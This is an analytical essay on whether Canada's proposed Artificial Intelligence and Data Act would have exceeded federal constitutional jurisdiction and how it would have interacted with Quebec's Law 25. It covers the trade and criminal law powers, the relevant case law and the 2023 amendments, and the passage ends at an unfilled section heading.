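# Did Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act exceed federal jurisdiction?

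## What the bill would have regulated, and how Canada divides law-making power

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on the design, development and use of AI systems in the private sector. François-Philippe Champagne, the federal innovation minister, introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

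Critics objected that AIDA would have regulated matters that the Canadian constitution assigns to the provinces. They also said it would have overlapped with existing provincial laws, especially Quebec's 2021 privacy reform (Law 25). No court ruled on either complaint, so judging them means comparing the bill's clauses with the constitution, roughly as a court would have done.

### Sections 91 and 92

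The Constitution Act, 1867 divides law-making authority between Parliament and the provincial legislatures, mostly through two lists, section 91 for Parliament and section 92 for the provinces. Lawyers call this the division of powers. Parliament therefore cannot pass a law simply because a problem is national. *Division of Powers* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019) explains that the lists are exclusive, so neither level of government can use a power listed for the other. The lists are also exhaustive, and *The Distribution of Legislative Powers*, a Library of Parliament study (Brideau, Brosseau and Lowenger, 2022), notes that any new field of legislation must fit under a power already in the Act, even if the field did not exist in 1867. The Act does not assign artificial intelligence as such to either level of government, so whether one of them can pass a particular AI law depends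 on what that law does.

Section 91(2) gives Parliament power over "the regulation of trade and commerce". Courts have never taken those words literally. If they did, the power would cover nearly every business rule in the country, and there would be no point in section 91 listing banking, interest and bankruptcy separately. *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, traces how judges settled on two branches: one for trade that crosses a provincial or national border, and a general branch, with a demanding test, for trade affecting the whole country.

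The main reason for this caution is section 92(13), which gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights in the province". According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Property and Civil Rights* (2019), constitutions before 1867 used the phrase for the whole of private law (property, contracts, torts and trusts), and courts have kept that sense, which has little to do with the freedoms in a bill of rights. Brideau and colleagues add labour law, consumer protection and the regulation of professions. So the relationship between an employer and the applicants it screens with software is ordinarily a provincial matter, unless the employer works in a federal field such as banking.

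Section 91(27) also gives Parliament power over criminal law. This power can apply to many areas of ordinary life (it supports the federal ban on tobacco advertising, for example) and does not depend on trade. But a statute falls under it only if it has a criminal-law purpose, such as public peace, order, security, health or morality, and contains a prohibition with a penalty.

### The order of a court's analysis

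A Canadian court starts by identifying the law's pith and substance, meaning its dominant purpose and effect. Judges read the text, including any statement of purpose, often together with parliamentary debates and government documents, and they consider how the law affects the people subject to it. A purpose clause is evidence but cannot settle the question, because Parliament could then give itself a power just by claiming to use it.

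The court then assigns that dominant matter to a head of power. If the matter falls under section 91, the law is valid even if it has side effects on provincial matters. A law that is mainly about property and civil rights is invalid, whatever its merits, because Parliament has no power to pass it. A court can also assess parts of a statute separately, which matters for AIDA because its regulatory duties and the offences it creates seem to rest on different powers.

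Overlap becomes relevant only after that. Under the double aspect doctrine, both levels of government may regulate the same subject, each for a purpose within its own powers. For example, Parliament makes drunk driving a crime, provinces suspend licences to keep their roads safe, and both laws apply to the same driver. If two valid laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the rule of paramountcy, and the provincial law stops operating to the extent of the conflict. Two laws conflict when nobody can obey both at once, or when the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one.

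The critics' two complaints therefore have different legal consequences. AIDA would have been invalid if it exceeded federal jurisdiction, but not merely because it overlapped with Law 25. Companies would have had to follow both laws, and in a true conflict the federal law would have prevailed. That may well be the more galling outcome for a province, but a federal law prevails only if it is valid.

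### The text of 2022

Clause 4 gave AIDA two purposes. One was to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in AI systems, by setting common requirements across Canada for their design, development and use. The other was to prohibit conduct that may result in serious harm to individuals or harm to their interests. The drafters evidently had sections 91(2) and 91(27) in mind. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, the Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) reads the clause similarly, as a sign that the government wanted to stay within its constitutional authority.

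Part 1 of AIDA carried out the first purpose and relied heavily on the term "regulated activity". This meant designing, developing or making available an AI system, managing its operations, or processing data about human activities for such a system, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. The federal case for Part 1 rests mostly on that trade requirement, which is hard to apply to design work because a company does it long before selling anything, so there may be no transaction to examine. Scassa instead considers whether the organisation operates for profit and has customers outside its home province or country. If so, AIDA would presumably have covered its AI activities in Canada. On that reading, Part 1 would not have applied to a Montreal firm that sold a hiring tool only within Quebec, but might have applied if the firm had even one client in Toronto.

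The duties in Part 1 fell mostly on people responsible for a "high-impact system". Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a comparison for the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, reproduce the original clauses together with the changes that the minister later proposed. In their 2022 form the duties were these:

| Clause | Duty | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
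| 6 | Establish measures for anonymizing data and for using or managing anonymized data | Content of the measures |
| 7 | Assess whether a system is high-impact | Criteria for "high-impact"; how to assess |
| 8, 9 | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output from a high-impact system, and monitor the mitigation | Content of the measures |
| 10 | Keep records of the measures and of the reasons behind the assessment | Details of the records |
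| 11 | Publish a plain-language description of a high-impact system | Time, manner and further content |
| 12 | Notify the minister if a high-impact system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | Meaning of "material harm"; details of the notice |

The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or financial loss, without requiring that the harm be serious. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who analyzed the bill clause by clause, complained that any scintilla of harm would meet the definition. A few clauses set their own threshold, such as clause 12, which used the word "material". The central duty in clause 8 did not, so the operator of a high-impact system would have had to plan for trivial financial losses as well as severe injuries. This breadth raises a problem for the division of powers because small losses between private parties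 are usually matters of contract and tort, which fall under provincial jurisdiction.

The bill would have let the minister demand records and order a company to undergo an audit at its own cost if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules. The minister could then have ordered the company to fix what the auditor found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the people responsible to stop using it or offering it. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner would have been an official in the minister's own department, not a separate regulator. A company that broke clauses 6 to 12 would have risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater.

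Part 2 of AIDA would have created crimes. Clause 38 made it an offence to possess or use personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from an offence. Clause 39 made it an offence to release a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or while reckless about that risk, if the harm or damage then occurred. It also covered releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and to cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss followed. Individuals would have faced up to five years less a day in prison, and companies would have faced fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenues.

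Scassa argues that AIDA's offences also depended on a regulated activity, which would make the trade and commerce power the main constitutional basis for the whole bill. That seems right for the regulatory offences in clause 30, but it does not fit the wording of clauses 38 and 39, which both begin with "every person" and contain no trade requirement. Parliament would have had to rely on the criminal law power alone for those two clauses.

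Clause 3 exempted federal government institutions from AIDA, along with any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or of the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could exempt other federal and provincial bodies by regulation. Provincial governments probably needed no exemption for systems they built themselves because, as Scassa points out, a federal law cannot constitutionally regulate their in-house activities. But a company that sold AI software across provincial borders would presumably have had to meet AIDA's requirements even when the buyer was a provincial ministry.

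### What the regulations would have decided

The items in the right-hand column of the table make the bill's constitutionality hard to assess. Under the 2022 text, a high-impact system was one that met criteria "established in regulations", and no regulations existed. Cabinet would also have decided what counted as a justification for biased output, which breaches attracted administrative penalties, and how large those penalties could be. Scassa thought the bill had so little substance that it was "almost a regulatory blank cheque". The government did not really hide this. Its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented the framework as a first step towards a new regulatory system.

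A law's effect is half of its pith and substance, and nobody could say whom AIDA's main duties would affect, because the 2022 text let cabinet decide which systems were "high-impact". If cabinet had confined the term to driving software for long-haul trucks, AIDA would have looked like a law about goods in interprovincial trade. If it had chosen hiring tools, tenant screening and hospital triage instead, the same clauses would have looked much more like a code of conduct for employers, landlords and hospitals, which mostly fall under provincial law.

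A federal lawyer could have used this vagueness to defend the bill. Courts presume that a statute is valid, the duties in Part 1 were limited to trade, and a province could always challenge a regulation that overreached. The provinces would reply that a court should judge AIDA by everything it let cabinet do, and that one phrase about trade does little to limit such broad powers. If the challenge came before any regulations existed, a court would probably have found the federal argument easier to accept. But accepting it would have postponed the hard question and left businesses uncertain in the meantime.

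### The amendments of November 2023

The most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians was for more clarity. In November 2023 Champagne answered it by sending the House of Commons industry committee (INDU) a full set of draft amendments, with a guide explaining them. They never became law, but they are the best evidence of what the government meant "high-impact" to cover. According to the guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a system would count as high-impact if an intended use fell within one of seven classes:

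1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. biometric processing to identify people (except to authenticate them with their consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating content on online platforms, or deciding how prominently to present it;
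5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which federal law already regulates;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them;
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted classes. Before doing so, it would have had to consider, among other things, whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately.

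The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems and machine learning models, which the 2022 text did not single out. Whoever first put a general-purpose system on the market, meaning one designed for use in many fields, including some that its developers did not foresee, would have had to assess its foreseeable adverse impacts, test the measures taken against them, make best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise its output as AI-generated, and have a third party assess compliance. A machine learning model, the trained component inside a system, would have carried lighter duties if its maker meant it for a high-impact system. These included measures on training data and bias, and a "model card" with information that regulations would specify. Operators of any AI system that a person might mistake for a human would have had to make sure that it identified itself. The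 amendments removed the separate duty on anonymized data. They left much of the detail to regulations, and the phrase "in accordance with the regulations" appears throughout the new clauses.

The most important change for the constitutional question was a new section 5.1, which replaced "regulated activity". Part 1 would have applied only to systems and models made available in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce, and to managing the operations of systems used in that trade. Companies would not have had to show compliance during research and development. This looks like a firmer basis for federal jurisdiction than the original, since offering a product across a border is more clearly an act of trade than designing it.

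The list of classes pointed toward provincial jurisdiction. Most hiring and most consumer services fall under property and civil rights, and section 92 names hospitals and the administration of justice as provincial matters. The department confirmed that AIDA would apply to a high-impact system that a company offered in interprovincial or international trade for use by police, courts or health authorities. A federal lawyer would fairly point out that the duties fell on the vendor, not on the hospital or the court. But in the same guide, the department described the right to equality and freedom from discrimination as the "cornerstone" of AIDA, and presented the first two classes as a way to put the protections of the Canadian Human Rights Act into practice. A province's lawyer would surely have cited that passage alongside clause 4 and asked the court whether trade was AIDA's purpose or only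 Parliament's means of reaching employers and service providers.

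## Testing the Act against Parliament's trade and criminal law powers

### Sookman's objection

Barry Sookman set out the constitutional complaint in *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, a June 2024 paper from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank. He begins with the trade requirement in Part 1 of AIDA, which he thinks would have excluded very little. He expects AI to be part of almost every product and service, and says almost all of these either cross a border or run on public clouds accessible from anywhere in Canada.

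The government would have defended AIDA by pointing to dangerous AI systems, but Sookman also argues that this defence is weaker if the law covers harmless ones too. The November 2023 amendments did not add a minimum threshold to the bill's definition of harm, and their list of high-impact uses covered systems whether or not they were likely to hurt anyone. He says this may call into question the need for a national law.

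He adds that Parliament has never tried to regulate a specific technology that is found everywhere, such as electricity or the microchip. It is therefore uncertain how the Supreme Court would apply the trade power to AIDA.

Sookman's conclusion is more cautious than the preceding argument suggests. In his heading, he writes only that AIDA "may intrude" on provincial jurisdiction. In the text, he writes that AIDA would inevitably intrude on or significantly overlap with that jurisdiction, but overlap alone would not make a federal law invalid. He expects a court challenge and does not predict who would win.

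He also concedes that Parliament has passed broad regulatory laws under the trade power, citing those on competition, bankruptcy, intellectual property, medical devices, dangerous consumer products, privacy and spam. Some of these are poor precedents for AIDA, because section 91 lists bankruptcy, patents and copyright separately, and courts have upheld much of Canada's food and drug law as criminal law. The privacy example is also unsettled. Scassa recounts that Quebec announced a challenge to the federal privacy law for businesses (PIPEDA) in 2003 but later dropped the challenge, and that a 2010 Federal Court case raised the issue without resolving it. Competition law and the anti-spam law are the most useful comparisons, since courts have upheld both under the trade power.

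### Trade across borders

AIDA's trade requirement uses the language of the interprovincial and international branch of section 91(2). Under this branch, Parliament can control trade that crosses a border, even if doing so has some effect on local business, but it cannot set production rules for a whole industry just because some of its products cross one.

In *Labatt Breweries v. Attorney General of Canada* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the trade power did not support federal standards for the composition of beer. The standards included a maximum alcohol content for "light beer", and Labatt was selling a stronger beer as "Special Lite". The standards applied to beer that never left the province where it was brewed, and they governed how brewers made their product rather than its movement between provinces.

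Unlike the beer standards, AIDA had a border requirement. But the 2022 text also regulated production, because its duties covered designing and developing AI systems. The proposed section 5.1 would have helped the case for federal jurisdiction by making the duties look more like conditions for selling a product in another province. Federal food law already does this by setting standards for produce that growers ship between provinces.

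This partly answers Sookman. If almost all AI products cross borders, then almost all trade in them is interprovincial or international, and nothing in section 91(2) limits Parliament to a small share of a market. But a cross-border sale does not turn everything the buyer later does into cross-border trade. If a landlord in Hamilton, Ontario, subscribes to an American tenant-screening service, the subscription is international trade, but the landlord's choice of a tenant is a local matter. AIDA also placed duties on people who managed a system's operations, and if those people included the landlord, the federal argument would have been much weaker. A court might have avoided the problem by reading the clause narrowly to cover the vendor but not the landlord.

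Scassa's worry about the trade requirement was nearly the opposite of Sookman's. National Magazine's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI* reports that at a Canadian Bar Association symposium in November 2023, Scassa called the trade power "limited" and said AIDA would miss AI in health care because it was "purely provincial". Both concerns can be right because they apply to different systems. A large vendor's product will usually cross a border, while a tool a hospital builds for its own wards will not. Sookman also complained that AIDA could lead to a "scatter gun" approach in health care, with federal rules for some systems but not for those developed within a province.

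### Trade as a whole

The general branch of the trade power can also cover business inside a single province. Scassa reads clause 4 of AIDA as relying on this branch, although the clause's wording fits the interprovincial branch better. The government based PIPEDA on the general branch, and that law applies to commercial activity within a province unless the province has a substantially similar law. AIDA, by contrast, would not have regulated purely local activity. The government could still have relied on both branches in court.

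The test for the general branch comes from *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld the right of businesses to sue under federal competition law. The court listed five factors:

1. The law is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. A regulatory agency continuously oversees the scheme.
3. The law is concerned with trade as a whole and not with a particular industry.
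4. The provinces, separately or together, could not constitutionally pass such a law.
5. Leaving out one or more provinces would jeopardize the scheme in the rest of the country.

The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor is decisive. *General Regulation of Trade Affecting the Whole Dominion*, a legal text on this branch, traces the first three factors to an earlier case, in which Chief Justice Laskin objected that Parliament had left enforcement to private lawsuits with no agency in charge.

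AIDA would have had little trouble meeting the first two criteria of the *General Motors* test. It contained a full set of duties, record-keeping requirements, audits, orders and penalties, which the minister or the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner would have overseen. In *Planned Obsolescence*, a report for a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) criticized the Commissioner's lack of independence from the minister. That is a serious policy concern, but the test requires only continuing oversight, which an official inside a department can provide.

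It is harder to say whether AIDA concerned trade as a whole. Sookman's point about ubiquity supports the government here, because a technology used in every industry is hard to describe as a single industry. The government could also have cited *3510395 Canada Inc. v. Canada* (2020), in which the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the anti-spam law under the general branch. That law also applies to a technology that every industry uses, and the court accepted that Parliament was protecting the electronic economy in general. The anti-spam law also has rules about installing software on other people's computers, so AIDA was perhaps less unprecedented than Sookman suggests.

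But spam damages a communication channel that all businesses share, whereas a biased hiring tool mainly harms the people it rejects. The government could reply that businesses and consumers will not adopt AI unless they trust it. This is a reasonable economic argument, but it applies to almost any consumer protection rule, and consumer protection is largely provincial.

The Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), where the federal government relied on the general branch to defend a proposed national securities law and lost unanimously. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rules Against Proposed Securities Act* explains that the court agreed that the stability of capital markets concerns trade as a whole. It rejected the statute because most of it dealt with the day-to-day regulation of securities contracts within the provinces. The government then worked with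 several provinces on a new plan, which included a narrower federal statute on risks to the entire financial system. The court approved that plan in *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018).

AIDA looks more like the statute that failed in 2011 than the one upheld in 2018. The amended bill covered decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and the cost of services, and it applied to harmless systems as well as dangerous ones. Sookman's complaint about the missing harm threshold matters most here, since the 2018 statute survived largely because it was confined to risks that threatened the national economy. A federal law about severe risks from widely used general-purpose systems would have had a better chance of being upheld.

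Asking what the provinces could do themselves leads to a similar split. In the 2011 case, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Unanimous Ruling Sinks Canadian Securities Act*, the court found that even provinces acting together could not sustain a national scheme to control systemic risk, partly because any province could later withdraw. But they could regulate the ordinary business of buying and selling securities. By the same logic, a province can tell local employers how to check a hiring tool before they use it. Controlling how a foreign company trains a general-purpose model used across Canada would be harder, although a province could set conditions for offering the model locally.

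On the last factor, suppose Alberta had no rules for hiring tools. Job applicants there would lose some protection, but Ontario's rules would still work. Spam is different because senders could move to the province without rules and send messages everywhere else. AIDA also left out AI systems that stayed within one province, so it would have been awkward for the government to claim that the scheme could not work with gaps.

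The general branch of the trade power therefore seems a weak basis for AIDA's rules on employment and services, and a more plausible one for its rules on general-purpose systems. For the rest of Part 1, the government would probably have done better to rely on Parliament's power over cross-border trade.

### Criminal law

Clause 4(b), on prohibiting harmful conduct, points to the criminal law power. The government's best precedent for basing the whole bill, including the duties in Part 1, on that power is *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances as criminal law by five votes to four. Those controls left it to ministers and cabinet to decide which substances to restrict and how, much as AIDA would have left the details to regulations.

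*Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) supports the opposite conclusion. A divided court struck down many federal rules on fertility treatment because they regulated medical practice and research, which are mostly provincial matters. AIDA's duties to assess risks, keep records and publish descriptions look more like those rules than a ban on dangerous conduct. A fine for breaching those duties would not have been enough to make them criminal law.

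The most recent major case on this power, *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), concerned a law somewhat like AIDA. The law made it a crime to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service, or to use someone's test results without written consent. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Three judges relied on threats to autonomy, privacy, equality and public health, while two relied on health alone. The four dissenting judges thought the law mainly regulated contracts and services, especially in insurance and employment, and so fell under provincial jurisdiction. Scassa cites the split as evidence that constitutional authority for laws about new technological risks is hard to find.

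The ruling on the genetic testing law helps the case for AIDA because it shows that Parliament can use criminal law to protect people from misuse of information in ordinary business dealings. But that law consisted of a few direct prohibitions, and even so, the court only narrowly upheld it. The federal government had itself argued that the law was invalid, so a province challenging AIDA could have used Ottawa's own arguments against it.

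Scassa points out that AIDA's offences depended on a regulated activity, which is another reason to doubt the criminal law basis. For the offences in clause 30, the appeal to criminal law is circular, as she says, and depends again on the trade power.

Clauses 38 and 39 avoided the circularity. In Austin and colleagues' text of the bill, the definition of "regulated activity" applied only to Part 1, and these two clauses were in Part 2. The Library of Parliament's summary also describes them without any trade requirement. They could have applied to someone who built an AI system at home and never sold it.

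Clause 39 has a strong claim to be criminal law because it required both a guilty state of mind and actual harm or loss. Clause 38, on personal information obtained through an offence, resembles the Criminal Code offence of possessing stolen property. But that offence requires that the property come from a fairly serious crime, while clause 38 covered information from any federal or provincial offence, including a minor breach of a provincial privacy law. A court would probably still have upheld clause 38, since it required knowledge or belief that the information came from an offence. The 2020 ruling gives this view only partial support, because three of the nine judges relied on privacy as a criminal law purpose.

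A court could have struck down Part 1 and left these two crimes in force, because they did not depend on the regulatory duties. But AIDA would then have lost most of its purpose, since clause 39 applied only after someone had suffered harm or loss.

### The professor and the Impact Assessment Act

After the bill died, the law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) argued that another Supreme Court ruling, *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), had left AIDA open to challenge. It gave the example of a computer science professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university. The firm said that Parliament has no jurisdiction over this professor, and that adding words about interprovincial trade to a statute does not change that.

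The 2023 case was about a federal law that let the government review large projects and decide whether they could go ahead. According to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), the majority found most of the law invalid for two reasons. First, a project's effects on federal matters could bring it under review, but the final decision was not based mainly on those effects and could depend on an open-ended list of other factors. Second, the law defined federal effects more broadly than the constitution allows.

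One can make a similar argument against AIDA. Cross-border trade would have brought an AI system under the law, but the law's duties concerned injury, financial loss and discrimination. The comparison is limited because a mine remains a local project even if it affects a federal matter such as fisheries, while the sale of software across a border is a federal matter that Parliament can attach conditions to. The ruling is a greater threat to AIDA where its duties would have applied to local uses, such as the Hamilton landlord's.

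The 2023 case also weakens the argument that courts should presume AIDA valid and deal with any excessive regulations later. The two dissenting judges took a similar approach, relying on the presumption of validity and on judicial review of individual decisions, but the majority rejected it. A court might therefore have been less willing to wait for AIDA's regulations than the presumption alone would suggest.

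The professor is a poor example, because the definition of regulated activity almost certainly excluded basic research with no connection to cross-border trade. Liauw and Krishnamurthy read AIDA as covering only private companies that developed AI for such trade. Scassa's reading would also exclude a university researcher with no customers from Part 1. McInnes Cooper is right that a purpose clause cannot create jurisdiction, but AIDA also used the trade requirement to limit who had duties under the Act, and that limit would have had legal effect.

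Other academics are harder to classify, such as a professor who develops a system under contract for an American company or publishes a model that businesses across Canada build into their products. Sookman feared that the 2023 amendments would burden individual researchers and open-source developers. The amendments would have applied only if someone made the model available in cross-border trade for use in a high-impact system, but it is unclear whether a free download counts as trade. Clause 38 would have made it an offence even for the professor in McInnes Cooper's example to knowingly use stolen personal information to develop an AI system. That offence would have been criminal law, which Parliament can apply to universities.

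### Two defences of the bill

In November 2022, Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal member of Parliament and parliamentary secretary, told the House of Commons on the government's behalf that Canada needed to regulate AI because the systems operate across national and provincial borders. She said AIDA would set clear, common rules across the country for organizations involved in international and interprovincial trade.

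The first of these points is a good argument under the interprovincial branch, at least for vendors. The second is mostly a policy argument. Businesses may well prefer one set of rules to ten, but the proposed securities law of 2011 also offered that, and it failed. Uniform rules also don't have to come from Parliament. McInnes Cooper suggested that a future government work with the provinces on a joint scheme through the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which prepares model laws.

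Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional law professor, concluded in a 2023 article for Policy Options that the bill was valid under both the trade and commerce power and the criminal law power. He reached this conclusion even though he had been Quebec's minister of Canadian intergovernmental affairs and did not want Ottawa to control AI in general.

Pelletier rejected two broader grounds for federal power. One is Parliament's residual power over matters that the constitution does not assign to the provinces. He argued that AI is a collection of existing federal and provincial matters, not a new one. The other is the "national concern" doctrine, which gives Parliament authority over certain matters that affect the whole country. The Supreme Court requires such a matter to be single, distinct and indivisible, with proof that the provinces cannot deal with it. Pelletier thought that AI met neither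 requirement. He saw it as a subject with a double aspect, meaning that Parliament and the provinces can each regulate it under their own powers.

Pelletier's view of the bill depended on how limited it was. He called it "very timid" about AI and thought it left the provinces plenty of room to lead. But he wrote before the November 2023 amendments, and nobody yet knew which systems would count as high-impact. He also did not test the bill against *Labatt* or the *General Motors* factors, so his article does not show how he would have justified federal rules for hiring and consumer services once the government added them to the high-impact list.

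## How the Act would have met Quebec's Law 25 and other provincial laws

If Pelletier was right that AI has a double aspect, a federal law and a provincial law could both apply to the same AI product. If AIDA was valid, companies might have had to satisfy two sets of rules and two regulators, and AIDA might have overridden Quebec's law where the two conflicted.

### What Law 25 requires

Quebec's legislature passed Law 25 in September 2021, nine months before Champagne introduced AIDA. Law 25, then called Québec's *Bill 64* (2021), amended the province's privacy statutes for public bodies and businesses. The business statute, Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), took effect in 1994 and was the first such law in Canada, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

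The amendments came into force in stages. The rules that matter most for AI, which cover automated decisions, privacy assessments and anonymized data, took effect on September 22, 2023, according to the law firm Fasken's guide to the changes, *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*.

Section 12.1 covers decisions that a business bases "exclusively" on automated processing of personal information. The business must tell the person about the automation no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose:

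- the personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it;
- the person's right to have that information corrected.

The person must also have a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision. Section 12.1 does not let anyone refuse automated processing or guarantee a different result. It also does not apply if an employee actually makes the final decision, even when software has ranked the candidates.

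Other sections apply earlier in a system's life. A business must carry out a privacy impact assessment before it acquires, develops or overhauls an information system that handles personal information. It must do another before sending such information outside Quebec, including to Ontario. Once the business has achieved the purpose for which it collected the information, it must destroy the information or anonymize it for a serious and legitimate use. Information is anonymized only if it is reasonably foreseeable that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly.

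Officials of the provincial regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can impose an administrative penalty on a company of up to $10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The statute expressly allows this for breaches of section 12.1. For offences, courts can impose fines from $15,000 to $25 million or 4 per cent of turnover, and double that for a repeat offence. The list of offences does not name section 12.1, but it includes using personal information unlawfully and disobeying an order of the Commission.

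### The missing exemption

PIPEDA, the federal privacy law, applies by default to commercial activity inside a province, but the federal cabinet can exempt that activity if the province has a "substantially similar" privacy law. The provincial law then applies instead, while PIPEDA still covers information that crosses the province's borders. Scassa lists Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia as the provinces with general private-sector laws that have this status. The CPPA would have kept this arrangement.

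Despite the exemption, Quebec announced in 2003 that it would challenge PIPEDA in its own Court of Appeal, though it later dropped the challenge. An exemption cannot really resolve an objection about jurisdiction, because the federal cabinet still decides whether a province's law is good enough.

Scassa points out that AIDA had no such exemption. Its trade requirement left purely local businesses to the provinces, but a company with customers outside its province would have been subject to AIDA even if that province had a strict law of its own.

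A Quebec company that sends personal information to Ontario already has to comply with both PIPEDA and Quebec's statute, but PIPEDA applies only to the information that crosses the provincial border. On Scassa's reading, AIDA would have applied to all of a company's AI activities in Canada once it had customers in another province, including its work for customers in its own province.

The November 2023 amendments offered a weak substitute, requiring cabinet to consider existing provincial laws before changing the list of high-impact uses. In his Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper, Sookman objects that this factor was not a binding condition and did not apply to the initial list, which included hiring. It was also poorly suited to accommodating one province's law, since removing hiring tools from the list because Quebec regulated them well would have removed them for Alberta and Ontario too.

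### A hiring tool sold in two provinces

Suppose a Montreal company sells software that reads job applications and rejects the weakest without human involvement. The company runs the software on its own servers for employers in Quebec and Ontario. Suppose also that AIDA had passed in its 2022 form and that its regulations had classified hiring tools as high-impact.

The two laws would have placed their main duties on different businesses. AIDA's duties would have fallen on the Montreal company, which developed and operated the tool. Section 12.1 of the Quebec statute applies to whoever uses personal information to make the decision, normally the employer. The Montreal company would still have duties under Quebec law as a developer and as a contractor holding other people's information. For example, its contracts would have to bar it from using the job applications for anything except the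 service or keeping them afterwards, so it could not store them to train its next model.

The table compares AIDA's clauses, as Austin and colleagues reproduce them, with the Quebec statute.

| Subject | AIDA, 2022 text | Law 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The company assesses whether the tool is high-impact, reduces risks of harm and biased output, and monitors the results | The company and its Quebec customers assess the effects on privacy |
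| Explanation | The company publishes a plain-language description of the tool | The employer tells applicants about the automated decision and gives reasons on request |
| Review | No right for applicants | The employer lets applicants put their case to an employee who can review the decision |
| Anonymized data | The company sets measures for anonymizing data and using it | The company and employers meet Quebec's standard whenever they anonymize information instead of destroying it |
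| Incidents | The company tells the minister about actual or likely material harm | Whoever holds the information reports privacy breaches that pose a risk of serious injury |
| Maximum administrative penalty | Left to regulations | $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Maximum fine for a company | $10 million or 3% of global revenues | $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, doubled for a repeat offence |

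Both laws set the maximum fine at the higher of the two amounts. If the Montreal company had revenues of $50 million a year, the fixed amounts would have applied. It would have risked up to $10 million for breaching AIDA's ordinary duties and up to $25 million for a first offence under the Quebec statute. With revenues of $1 billion, the percentages would have applied, and Quebec's maximum would still have been higher, at $40 million compared with $30 million under AIDA. AIDA also allowed a defence of due diligence.

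AIDA's separate crimes carried higher fines. One of them, clause 38, covered personal information obtained through an offence and depended partly on provincial law. If the Montreal company had trained its tool on applications that it knew a data broker had collected in violation of Quebec's statute, it could have committed a federal crime as well as a provincial offence.

Each law limits double punishment. AIDA would have prevented the government from treating the same breach as both an administrative violation and an offence, and Quebec's Commission cannot impose an administrative penalty after prosecutors have laid charges for the same breach. But neither rule covers penalties under the other government's law.

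### Could the company obey both?

The Act and Quebec's Law 25 could mostly have operated together. Publishing a general description of a hiring tool would not have stopped an employer from giving a rejected applicant specific reasons. The 2023 amendments would also have required the company supplying the tool to build in whatever human oversight features the regulations specified, which might have made it easier for employers to offer the review that Quebec requires.

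Anonymization was the clearest overlap in the 2022 text. Scassa gives the example of a Quebec company making high-impact systems, which would have had to follow both Quebec's anonymization standard and AIDA's if its business crossed provincial borders. Following both would have been inconvenient, but a company can do so by meeting the stricter one. The 2023 amendments dropped AIDA's anonymization duty, but cabinet could still have regulated the data used to develop a system.

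Retention rules might have caused more trouble. Federal regulations might have required the company to keep applications for several years so that an auditor could check for bias, while Quebec's statute requires a business to destroy or anonymize information it no longer needs. But the Quebec rule makes an exception for retention periods set by "an Act", which may include federal law. The statute also lets a business disclose personal information without consent when an official has the power to demand it, so the company could have complied with a federal order for its records. If the two rules still conflicted, the federal rule would have overridden Quebec's, but the rest of Law 25 would have continued to apply.

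A company could also have argued that Quebec's extra rules frustrated AIDA's purpose of setting common requirements across Canada, because companies' duties would still have varied by province.

The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Law Society of British Columbia v. Mangat* (2001). Federal law allowed people who were not lawyers to represent clients for a fee at immigration hearings, and the court held that a province could not forbid this. It reached the opposite result in *Rothmans, Benson & Hedges v. Saskatchewan* (2005). Federal law let shops display tobacco, and Saskatchewan banned displays wherever minors could enter. The court found no conflict, because shops could obey both laws and Parliament had not meant to give them a right to display tobacco.

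AIDA seems closer to the tobacco case. It imposed duties on companies but did not guarantee that a compliant tool could be sold everywhere without further conditions. Clause 26 also let the minister pass information to provincial regulators to help them enforce provincial laws, which implied that those laws would continue to apply. A court would therefore probably have treated AIDA's requirements as a minimum that Quebec could add to. Detailed federal regulations might have changed this, for instance by expressly permitting something that Quebec prohibits.

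### Two regulators

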